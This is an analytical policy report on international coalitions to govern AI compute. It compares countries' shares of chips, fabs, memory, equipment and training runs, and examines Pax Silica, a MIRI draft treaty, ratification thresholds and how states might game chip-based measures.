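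In October 2026, Epoch AI used input-output tables to model a disruption in Taiwan and a break in trade between the United States and China. It estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. One likely reason is that China assembles much of the world's electronics, in factories that would have to stop without chips. Value added does not reflect this exposure, since the United States earns more than three times as much from the chip industry as China does.

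This is closer to what a coalition needs to know, because it concerns what a country would lose if its supplies stopped. But like the simple form of the denial test, the standard method assumes that inputs are used in fixed proportions, so it can overstate the loss. The tables also don't distinguish a $40,000 accelerator from thousands of cheap car chips with the same total cost.

China's exposure therefore comes largely from phones, cars and other goods that have little to do with frontier AI, so the factor of 2.7 doesn't mean China would lose 2.7 times as much AI compute. Building an input-output model of AI computing itself would require knowing which developers rent which chips, how many chips smugglers move and how easily one chip can replace another, and there is little reliable data on any of these.

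## Which states count under each measure

The United States ranks first or second on all six measures if Micron's memory counts as American. No other state does so on more than two. The table collects the figures from the earlier sections, and a blank cell means there is no reliable figure.

| State | AI compute (location, 2022 to mid-2026) | Fabs under 20 nm (location, September 2025) | Fabs at 5 nm and below (location, 2025–26) | Equipment sales (headquarters, 2025) | HBM revenue (headquarters, Q2 2026) | Training runs of at least 10²⁵ FLOP (developer, to mid-2025) | Value added (mixed rules, 2022) |
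|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 24% | | About 45% | 18% | 79% | 38% |
| China | About 10% | 11% | | 6.5% | At most 1% | 12% | 11% |
| Taiwan | | 45% | About 90% | | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| South Korea | | About 11% | | | 82% | 0% | 12% |
| Japan | | | | Up to 25% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Netherlands | | | | Just over 20% | 0% | 0% | |
| Rest of the EU | Under 5%* (May 2025) | | | | 0% | 6% | 11%* |
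| United Kingdom | | | | | 0% | 0% or 18% | |
| Gulf states | | | | | 0% | 3% | |

An asterisk marks a figure for the whole EU, including the Netherlands. China's HBM figure is its expected share of gigabytes in 2026, because the revenue data include no Chinese companies. The United Kingdom's 18% share of training runs depends on counting Google DeepMind as British, which would cut the American share to 61%.

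Most of the states left blank in the compute column probably have little AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues know of no major AI chip cluster operating in South Korea, Australia or Italy. They estimate that all the large AI data centres reported in Europe together have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana.

### How many states it takes to reach 90%

Suppose a coalition starts with the largest state on a measure and adds the next largest until it reaches 90% of the total. The cutoff is arbitrary, but using the same one for every measure makes the lists of states comparable.

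| Measure | States, largest first | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute, known clusters (May 2025) | United States, China | 90% |
| AI compute, customs records | United States, China, then an unknown number of smaller hosts | 82% after two |
| Fabs under 20 nm | Taiwan, United States, China, South Korea | Just over 90% |
| Fabs at 5 nm and below | Taiwan | About 90% |
| Equipment sales | United States, Japan, Netherlands | About 90% |
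| EUV machines | Netherlands | 100% |
| HBM, by headquarters | South Korea, United States | Almost 100% |
| HBM, by location | South Korea, then Japan or Taiwan | At least 91% |
| Training runs of at least 10²⁵ FLOP | United States, China | 91% |
| Training runs of at least 10²⁶ FLOP | United States | 100% |
| Value added | United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, China, EU | 95% |

The United States and China are the most important states when measuring by compute or training runs. The most important are Taiwan when measuring by leading-edge fabs and the Netherlands when measuring by EUV machines.

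The value list is the longest because most of its shares are similar. Leaving out any one of the six states lowers the total to 84% or less. Because the list includes nearly everyone, it is not much help in choosing members.

China is on the lists for four of the six measures, although many of these coalitions want to restrict it. If every country except China joined, the coalition would cover about 90% of compute, 89% of fabs under 20 nanometres, 88% of training runs and 89% of value added. A coalition that excludes China therefore can't set a target much above 90% on those measures. It could reach 93% on equipment and 99% on HBM.

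### The same coalitions on every measure

The next table shows scores for several groups, including the signatories of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative. "Four suppliers" means Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Where a cell gives a range, the lower figure includes only shares known to belong to members, and the higher figure also includes all shares that might belong to them.

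| Group | AI compute | Fabs under 20 nm | Fabs at 5 nm and below | Equipment | HBM (headquarters) | Training runs | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 24% | At most 10% | 45% | 18% | 79% | 38% |
| United States and China | 82% | 35% | At most 10% | 52% | 18–19% | 91% | 49% |
| Four suppliers | At most 18% | 56–65% | 90% or more | 45% | 82% | 0% | 35–46% |
| Four suppliers and United States | 72–90% | 80–89% | 90% or more | 90% | 99% or more | 79% | 73–84% |
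| Pax Silica signatories | 72–90% | 35–44% | At most 10% | 90–93% | 99% or more | 79–85% | 73–78% |
| Pax Silica signatories and Taiwan | 72–90% | 80–89% | 90% or more | 90–93% | 99% or more | 79–85% | 84–89% |

The coalitions in the second and third rows have nearly opposite strengths. The United States and China have most of the installed chips and have done nearly all the large training runs, but they host at most a tenth of leading-edge fabrication and make no EUV machines. The four suppliers host little compute and have no training run on the list, but they host at least 90% of leading-edge fabrication, account for 82% of HBM and make all EUV machines.

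South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) show the same reversal on a smaller scale. South Korea makes most of the world's HBM, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre there takes about 40 months to go from approval to running chips. Before the war with Iran, it took about 22 months in the UAE, which makes no HBM.

Taiwan's membership makes no visible difference to Pax Silica's share of compute or training runs, but it raises the group's share of leading-edge fabs from at most 10% to 90% or more.

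### Which coalitions could deny chips or build them

In the denial and self-sufficiency tests below, leading-edge fabs and HBM set the limits for now. After machines wear out, the limits come from the two kinds of tool with the fewest suppliers: EUV machines, which are all Dutch, and physical vapour deposition tools, which are 86% American and 10% Chinese. All figures are shares of normal world output.

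| Group | Outsiders' maximum now | Outsiders' maximum after machines wear out | Group's maximum alone now |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 82% | 14% | 0% |
| United States and China | About 82% | 4% | At most 1% |
| Four suppliers | At most 1% | 0% | At least 82% |
| Four suppliers and United States | At most 1% | 0% | 90% or more |
| Pax Silica signatories | At most 19% | 0% | At most 10% |
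| Pax Silica signatories and Taiwan | At most 1% | 0% | 90% or more |

The United States scores zero on its own because Micron makes its HBM in other countries. The four suppliers score well on denial because the governments of Japan and Taiwan, where those plants are, could stop Micron's exports from them.

These limits don't count chip design as a constraint, so they understate American power. Without Nvidia's designs, TSMC would still have the wafers but far fewer good accelerator designs to use them for. The US government could also use the foreign direct product rule against TSMC and SK hynix, which both depend on American tools.

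The 1% limit leaves out the accelerators that China makes with older processes and ordinary memory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect China to produce only 1–2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, which suggests these accelerators don't yet add much.

In the long run, none of the groups is self-sufficient. The four suppliers and the United States would have ASML but not Zeiss, its German optics supplier. Pax Silica includes Germany but not Switzerland, the main source of vacuum valves. Every group without China would need another source of rare-earth magnets. Valves are probably much easier to replace than EUV optics, so Switzerland should not be given the same weight as the Netherlands.

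### What happens when a member leaves

The removal test is most informative for the four suppliers and the United States, because each supplies something different. The table assumes that the departing member sells to outsiders and stops selling to its former partners.

| Member that leaves | Outsiders' maximum | Remaining members' maximum alone |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | At most 19% | At most 10% |
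| South Korea | At most 10% | At most 18% |
| Japan | At most 10% | Near zero once EUV photoresist runs out |
| Netherlands | At most 1% | Little change until EUV machines need replacing |
| United States | At most 10% | At least 82% until American tools need replacing |

If the coalition lost any one member, it could still keep outsiders' output below a fifth of normal for a time. But if that member were Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, the coalition could no longer build chips in quantity.

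A US departure appears harmless in the table only because that row covers new chips. If the United States left, the coalition's share of installed compute would fall from at least 72% to at most 18%, and the remaining members would have no developer with a known training run above 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration, is the closest thing to an existing compute coalition. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an early analysis of the initiative, found no new semiconductor policy in it. The scores above measure what the signatories could do together, but the signatories have not promised to withhold anything.

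Pax Silica began in Washington on 12 December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Other accounts, including the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* and Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel*, add the Netherlands and the UAE.

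The list of seven is correct. The Hudson Institute (2026) names the same seven and describes Qatar and the UAE, which joined in January, as the eighth and ninth signatories. That numbering rules out an earlier signature by the UAE or the Netherlands. The longer lists probably include states that took part in the launch without signing the declaration at the time.

India, Finland, Sweden and the Philippines had joined Pax Silica by the time Norway signed on 6 May 2026. The largest expansion came at a second summit in June. According to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026), a European Commission official flew to the United States on 23 June with a mandate from the EU's member governments to sign. The Netherlands and Germany also signed that week.

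Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, said the June summit brought nine new signatories, but MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the State Department named ten. Greece may explain the difference, because Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* includes it among the ten, although Focus Taiwan had listed it as a signatory months earlier.

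The total after the summit was 24. ITIF counts 25 by August, after Italy signed at the end of July.

The 25 signatories are the EU and 24 states, six of which are EU members. If the EU's signature commits only its institutions, the group has 24 states. If it commits all 27 EU members, the group has 45 states, and France's two training runs count towards the group's share. For chip controls, the Dutch signature matters more than the EU's, because the Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences.

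The AI Opportunity Statement, a separate text, has 35 signatories. It favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, so signing it does not show that a state is willing to limit AI. Estonia signed it in June but joined Pax Silica only as an observer, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

**Taiwan** has not signed the declaration, although the headline of Liu and Chen's *Taiwan-US sign Pax Silica Declaration to boost trusted AI and advanced robotics* suggests it did. On 27 January 2026, Taiwanese and American representatives signed a joint statement endorsing the declaration's principles. In June, Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) still described Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant". The Stimson Center notes that US officials have hinted Taiwan might sign later.

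Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, explained the arrangement by saying that the United States didn't want to duplicate economic talks already under way with Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan. Taiwan's diplomatic position probably mattered too. China claims the island as its territory, and most governments, including the American one, have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so some signatories might have hesitated to sign alongside it.

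Taiwan's failure to sign matters less than the scores imply if it acts with the group anyway, and in its January statement it promised close coordination. But Taiwan takes part only through an agreement with the United States. It has made no commitment to the other signatories, and if its relationship with the United States broke down, the group would again have at most 10% of leading-edge fabs.

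**The November declaration.** On 15 November 2026, the seven founders signed a further declaration in San Francisco with India, Qatar and the UAE. Its aims include preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*), so it is closer to chip control than the original declaration. The ten signatories have about 70% of equipment sales and nearly all HBM by company headquarters. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed, so the group has at most a tenth of leading-edge fabs and no maker of EUV machines.

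It is also unclear what the ten states will do. The text proposes five working groups, including one on technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million the State Department wants for a Pax Silica fund has been appropriated or spent.

The State Department plans to spend up to $50 million on a system that verifies cargo cryptographically, starting in Panama. If the system worked and spread to Asian ports, it could improve the measures by showing more reliably where AI chips end up, which is the weakest part of the location data.

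The coalition seems to have changed how it chooses members. The Elcano Royal Institute argued that the early members either controlled a frontier bottleneck or had capital to invest, and that India, Vietnam and Malaysia were absent because they had no frontier capability. India joined soon afterwards. Later signatories such as El Salvador and Kazakhstan would add almost nothing to any of the six measures.

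Minerals and shipping better explain the choice of some later Pax Silica members. The US announcement in The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) gives Norway a leading role in diversifying mineral supplies, and Panama sits on a major trade route. The Elcano Royal Institute puts China's share of rare-earth mining at 69% and its share of refining at almost 90%. By those figures, Pax Silica is far from 90% coverage on minerals, the measure its newer members best fit.

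Members can also doubt whether the coalition's leading state will keep giving them access to AI. In June 2026 the US government suddenly cut foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and later reversed the decision. According to the Asia Society, India then asked for an assurance that this would not happen again. A signatory without its own frontier developer has no guaranteed access to the AI produced by the coalition's 79% of training runs.

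### Carnegie's coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, choose members by political system. Besides the United States, they name Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and India as potential partners, and they count Taiwan's fabs among the group's strengths.

They would work with the Gulf states but avoid relying on them, given those governments' ties to China, their interest in AI for surveillance, and the danger of war. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain.

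The proposal relies mainly on installed compute by location, looking several years ahead, so it also considers electricity and capital, which none of the six measures includes. The United States generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours of electricity and China about 9,500, apparently in 2023. Adding the listed allies and India would put the democracies well ahead of China. On capital, Phillips-Robins and colleagues point to American stock markets, about $18 trillion of listed European companies, and Norway's state fund, which is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's.

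Electricity supply is a good guide to which states can host data centres, but a poor guide to which can fill them with chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have doubts about relying on the Gulf, and cite a forecast that AI data centres will need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. Their doubts look justified, because running 100 gigawatts all year would take about 880 terawatt-hours, more than the Gulf states' entire output in 2023. The same amount would be only about 9% of China's current generation, and they acknowledge that China has enough power for every chip it can plausibly make. China is limited by fabs and memory, so more electricity in the democracies would do nothing to restrict it.

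Speed may matter more than the totals. In their financial model, a one-year delay to a 100-megawatt American data centre costs about $550 million, which is more than the cost of doubling its electricity price. Projects in Germany take about 42 months, so it is one of the least useful members by that standard, although Zeiss makes it one of the most useful under the equipment measure.

A coalition of the democracies would probably score about the same on the six measures as Pax Silica with Taiwan, because the Pax Silica signatories it excludes have small shares. The choice between the two coalitions therefore depends mostly on politics and future building sites.

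Phillips-Robins and colleagues also warn that middle powers might organise without the United States, an approach that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has advocated. In theory, the four suppliers would be the strongest such group. They could stop almost everyone else's new production, but they would have to replace American designs and build far more data centres to use the chips themselves.

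### A coalition led by the United States and China

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition. The coalition would limit the size of training runs, and its members would track AI chips to check that everyone complied.

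This choice of leaders fits the counts of installed compute and training runs, because the pair have 82% of the compute and 91% of the runs. It also includes the state most able to build a rival supply chain. The main weakness of the other coalitions is that they leave that state out.

The production measures count against a coalition of only the two leaders, because outsiders could still make up to about 82% of normal chip output. World compute is growing 2.6-fold a year, so a year's production adds about 1.6 times the existing stock. If outsiders made and kept 82% of that production and the two leaders added nothing, the leaders' share of the stock would fall from 82% to about 35% within a year.

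That is an extreme case, because the outsiders would need designs to replace Nvidia's and data centres that take two to four years to build. The pair also control 96% of physical vapour deposition tools, so outsiders would struggle to expand their fabs. But the calculation shows why two governments with most of today's chips would soon need the suppliers' cooperation.

If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States and China, the six would have about 97% of chipmaking equipment sales, nearly all high-bandwidth memory and at least 91% of fabs under 20 nanometres. Taiwan would be the hardest to admit, because Beijing would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. The World Trade Organization offers a precedent for getting round this, since China and Taiwan are both members and Taiwan joined as a separate customs territory.

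## How large a share is enough

Even a coalition of the United States, China and the four main suppliers would not hold all AI chips. A few per cent of the world's AI compute is now enough to train a model as large as any known one. A coalition therefore needs to know how many chips remain outside it, as well as what percentage of them it holds.

### What 5% of the world's chips can do

Suppose a coalition had held 95% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. On Stanford HAI's total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, outsiders would have had 855,000. The time they would need for a training run is:

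days = run size in FLOP ÷ (H100-equivalents × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

The last number is the number of seconds in a day. At a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the outsiders could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, in about 34 days. With a fifth of their chips, they would need about 170 days.

Both the world's stock of AI chips and the largest training runs have grown since then. The world probably has at least 40 million H100-equivalents now, and 5% of 40 million is 2 million. If frontier runs have followed the trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest today is about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

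| Size of run | 855,000 H100-equivalents (5% at end of 2025) | 2 million (5% now) | 400,000 (a fifth of 5% now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 17 days | 7 days | 36 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 34 days | 14 days | 72 days |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 170 days | 72 days | 362 days |

These times assume that the chips are running, under one developer's control, networked together and free for training. None of that is guaranteed.

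Some delivered chips have not yet been installed. Epoch AI estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. If the outsiders' chips were similarly delayed, the times would be 25% longer with a three-month delay and 67% longer with a six-month delay.

The outsiders may also be rivals who won't share computing power, but a single site can be enough for a large training run. Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, China, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That was under 1% of the world's stock, yet it could repeat Grok 4's training in about 111 days or complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 223 days.

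Networking matters more when the chips are spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but limit their outside connections, so that the chips could run models that answer users' questions but not take part in a large training run. A coalition could impose such limits on its members' chips, but not on those of outsiders who refused inspection.

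The least realistic assumption is that every chip is available for training. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute to serve users and half for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that most of the company's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. If the same was true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's total compute. The column for a fifth of the chips is therefore a better guide to an ordinary company, though a government in a hurry could interrupt all other work to free up chips.

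The chips could run faster or slower than the table assumes. An H100 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI says leading labs now use widely for training, so the times could be nearly half as long. But Epoch AI considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's. If outsiders achieved 20% utilisation instead of 40%, every time in the table would double.

How long outsiders would be willing to train also matters. Epoch AI expects training runs longer than about nine months to be a poor choice, because developers can usually do better by waiting for faster chips and better methods. Outsiders who can't buy new chips have less reason to wait. If nine months is the limit, a 10²⁷ FLOP run needs about 106,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.3% of the current world stock. A coalition relying only on control of chips would need to cover about 99.7% of the stock to rule out such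 a run, assuming one outsider had all the rest.

### Relative and absolute standards

Whether 95% is enough depends on the coalition's goal. Under a relative standard, the share is enough if the coalition's members stay ahead of everyone else. This suits a coalition that wants to build the best AI, or to use its lead for defence, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before outsiders can exploit them. Under an absolute standard, the share is enough only if no outsider can reach a given capability. This suits a coalition that believes nobody should build certain systems.

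The next table applies both to a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents. The head start is how long outsiders would take to match the members' current compute if their own compute grew 2.6-fold a year. The last column assumes outsiders use a fifth of their chips.

| Coverage | Members' compute relative to outsiders' | Head start | Outsiders' time for a 10²⁷ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 times | 1.5 years | 18 days |
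| 90% | 9 times | 2.3 years | 36 days |
| 95% | 19 times | 3.1 years | 72 days |
| 99% | 99 times | 4.8 years | 362 days |

A coalition with 95% coverage has 19 times as much compute as everyone else, which would satisfy most relative standards. But it would not be enough to prevent a 10²⁷ FLOP run outside the coalition, because outsiders could finish such a run in ten weeks.

A head start in compute also exaggerates the lead in what AI can do. About seven times as much compute is located in the United States as in China, a head start of about two years by the same calculation. Yet Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is only six to seven months behind the best closed models. This compares open and closed models on one kind of task, so it doesn't measure the overall gap between the two countries, but it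 is a good reason to check a relative standard against test results.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt has to reach every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

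They therefore set limits on computation and chips, with no target for coverage. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit DeepSeek's R1 would far exceed, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) together outside a monitored site.

At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single hidden group is not much of a threat. But a hundred such groups working together would need only 18 days. The cap works only if hidden groups are hard to connect, or if inspectors can find most of them.

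Absolute standards are hard to set in practice because nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and set their limits low to be safe. A low limit means supervising many more developers, including some that analysts don't know about. Epoch AI warns that the true number of published models above thresholds as low as 10²³ FLOP could easily be four times its projections.

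A coalition that fails an absolute standard may still be worth having. Raising coverage from 80% to 99% lengthens the outsiders' 10²⁷ FLOP run from 18 days to about a year, and governments could use that year to negotiate or prepare defences.

### More efficient training

A limit on compute weakens as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10²⁵ in three years, and a nine-month training run would need about 3,900 H100-equivalents instead of 106,000. No estimate of the world's stock of chips is accurate enough to show that 3,900 are missing.

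The real rate of improvement is hard to measure. The earlier comparison of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Grok 4 rests on two very uncertain compute estimates. Stanford HAI also cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4. It attributes Olmo's performance to careful selection and cleaning of training data, and calls the two models comparable on several tests. "Comparable" is generous, since in its own chart of results on a school mathematics competition, Olmo 3 scores 78% and Grok 4 scores 93%. Parameter count alone also doesn't determine how much compute a model took to train.

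Outsiders with few chips would struggle to discover such methods, because research takes compute too. GPT-5's final training used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks its development probably used more once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Copying a published method takes far less compute, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as chips, although limits on research are much harder to verify. The alternative is to keep lowering the compute limit, and each reduction brings in more sites and developers.

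### New chips outside the coalition

The outsiders' share also changes as they add chips:

future outside share = share today × (outside growth ÷ world growth)^years

Here are the results for outsiders who start with 5% of the world's 40 million H100-equivalents, if the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, to about 700 million after three years. The last column again assumes the outsiders use a fifth of their chips.

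| Outsiders' growth per year | Share after three years | H100-equivalents | Time for a 10²⁷ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2 million | 72 days |
| 1.5-fold | 1% | 6.8 million | 21 days |
| 2.6-fold | 5% | 35 million | 4 days |
| 4-fold | 18% | 128 million | 1 day |

The 1.5-fold case is the most awkward for a coalition. Its coverage rises from 95% to 99%, and its members' compute grows from 19 times that of outsiders to about 100 times. But over the same period, the time outsiders need for a 10²⁷ FLOP run falls from 72 days to 21. If efficiency also improved threefold each year, outsiders could match the result of that run in less than a day.

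A developer that can buy or rent from anywhere in the world can grow fourfold, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. Outsiders cut off from the main suppliers would probably grow much more slowly, as the forecasts for Huawei suggest.

Even so, Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. That is under 4% of Nvidia's production but slightly more than the 855,000 in the opening calculation. Without the chips designed for processing prompts, about 500,000 would remain, enough to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 58 days at 40% utilisation. A rival held to 4% of the leader's production can therefore still train large models, even if the leader may stay comfortably ahead.

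A single new site can also change the residual. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates, which the local company G42 owns, is due to have 2 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, according to Epoch AI. At current growth rates, that would be less than 2% of the world's stock. If the country were outside the coalition and took over the site, it could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run there in two weeks.

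### Numerical thresholds in treaties

Several environmental and arms-control treaties take effect only after a specified number of states ratify them. The main purpose of this threshold is to reassure governments that they won't be bound while their competitors remain free. The level of participation that makes it fair to start can be well below the level needed to solve the problem.

| Treaty | Needed to take effect | Basis | Who could block it alone |
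|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 states with two-thirds of consumption | Estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | No single state |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of emissions | Industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | Nobody at first; Russia after the United States withdrew |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 parties with 55% of emissions | All parties' latest reported greenhouse gas emissions | No single state |
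| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All 44 named states | States that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors | Any of the 44 |

The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only once states accounting for two-thirds of 1986 consumption had joined. A state needed more than a third of that consumption to block it alone, and the United States, the largest consumer, had roughly 30%. Governments agreed the text after 1986, so no state could gain weight by consuming more. Two-thirds was a reasonable place to start because the protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with states that stay out, and the prospect of access to the members' market would help to bring them in.

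Under the Kyoto Protocol, the United States had about 36% of the relevant emissions and Russia about 17%. The treaty could take effect if one of them stayed out, but not if both did. When the United States rejected it in 2001, Russia gained a veto. Russia ratified only in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Using 1990 emissions increased Russia's weight, because its emissions had fallen steeply since the collapse of the Soviet Union. China's emissions did not count, because the percentage covered only industrialised countries.

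The Paris Agreement applied the same two thresholds to a much broader base of emissions. China had about 20% of the total and the United States about 18%, so even the two together could not have blocked it. These percentages were not quite comparable, because China's latest reported figure was for 2005 and the American one was for 2013.

For the test ban, negotiators listed the 44 states that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the talks, since any of them might be able to build a bomb. The list sensibly covered the states that mattered, but requiring all of them to ratify gave each one a veto. India objected to being listed and has never signed. Eight of the listed states have never ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the treaty is still not in force after thirty years, although more than 170 states have ratified it. Its monitoring stations already operate, and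 a coalition could likewise begin tracking chips before its main limits took effect.

If an AI treaty measured coverage by where compute is installed, the United States could meet a 55% or two-thirds threshold alone, and no group without it could. A threshold based on leading-edge fabs would give the same power to Taiwan, and one based on high-bandwidth memory would give it to South Korea. The result also depends on the date and the method of measurement. With a 90% threshold, China would have a veto according to the catalogue of known clusters, but estimates from customs records are too close to the cutoff to tell.

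### Why emissions add up and AI capability doesn't

The percentage covered is a more meaningful measure for emissions than for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from, so if the states outside a climate treaty emit 5% of the total, they cause about 5% of the new warming, whether there is one of them or twenty. A treaty that covers the other 95% therefore deals with most of the problem.

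With AI chips, how the 5% is divided matters a great deal. One outsider with 2 million H100-equivalents could complete a 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run in 72 days. Twenty outsiders with 100,000 each would each need about four years, unless they pooled their chips. Once one of them had trained the model, it could copy the weights to the other nineteen at almost no cost.

Economists call a goal that any one participant can ruin a weakest-link problem. Smallpox eradication is the standard example, because a single country with the disease could reinfect the others. Preventing a dangerous model is similar, so if the standard is absolute, a list of capable states is a better starting point than a percentage. The list should identify the states the coalition needs to reach, but no state on it should be able to stop the others from starting, as each listed state can under the test-ban treaty. Scher and colleagues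 propose a governing council that starts with only the United States and China, adds other states over time, and requires the consent of only a small number of governments for changes.

### Gaming the measure

Once a measurement determines who must obey a rule, states and companies have a reason to alter what is measured. Under the Kyoto Protocol's credit system, factories in China and India earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were so valuable that some factories apparently produced more of the gas to destroy it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

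AI companies already design products around numerical limits. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's H800 and H20 and AMD's MI308X among the chips designed around US export controls. The H800 kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower connections between chips, because the original rule restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both speeds. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

A treaty that counted H100-equivalents would encourage chips with modest 8-bit ratings but excellent memory and connections, because the count would understate their usefulness. A state could also buy from small chip designers, which Epoch AI's sales data leave out. Developers could reclassify training by splitting one run into several or moving computation into experiments and data preparation.

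Relocation is easy under most attribution rules. A company can build its next data centre in a state that hasn't joined the treaty if chips are counted by location, or move its headquarters there if they are counted by headquarters. DayOne began as the international arm of the Chinese company GDS and is now based in Singapore. Its site in Johor, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. The companies separated for ordinary business reasons, but the separation changed which country those chips would be assigned to in a count by headquarters. A treaty could reduce the incentive to relocate by counting a chip as covered if it falls under a member's authority by either rule.

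States could also hide chips. The median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. A hidden stock of that size would be less than 2% of the world total, but it could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 44 days. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres if the chips were spread over many sites.

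Fixing a base date before negotiations begin, as the Montreal Protocol did, would stop states from adjusting their stock to gain votes or exemptions. It wouldn't reveal hidden chips, and current estimates of the world's stock are far too rough to do so. An error of 1% in those estimates is 400,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times what a nine-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires. A coalition with an absolute standard has to count individual chips as they leave the factory, because it can't tell from an estimate of its share whether an outsider has enough.
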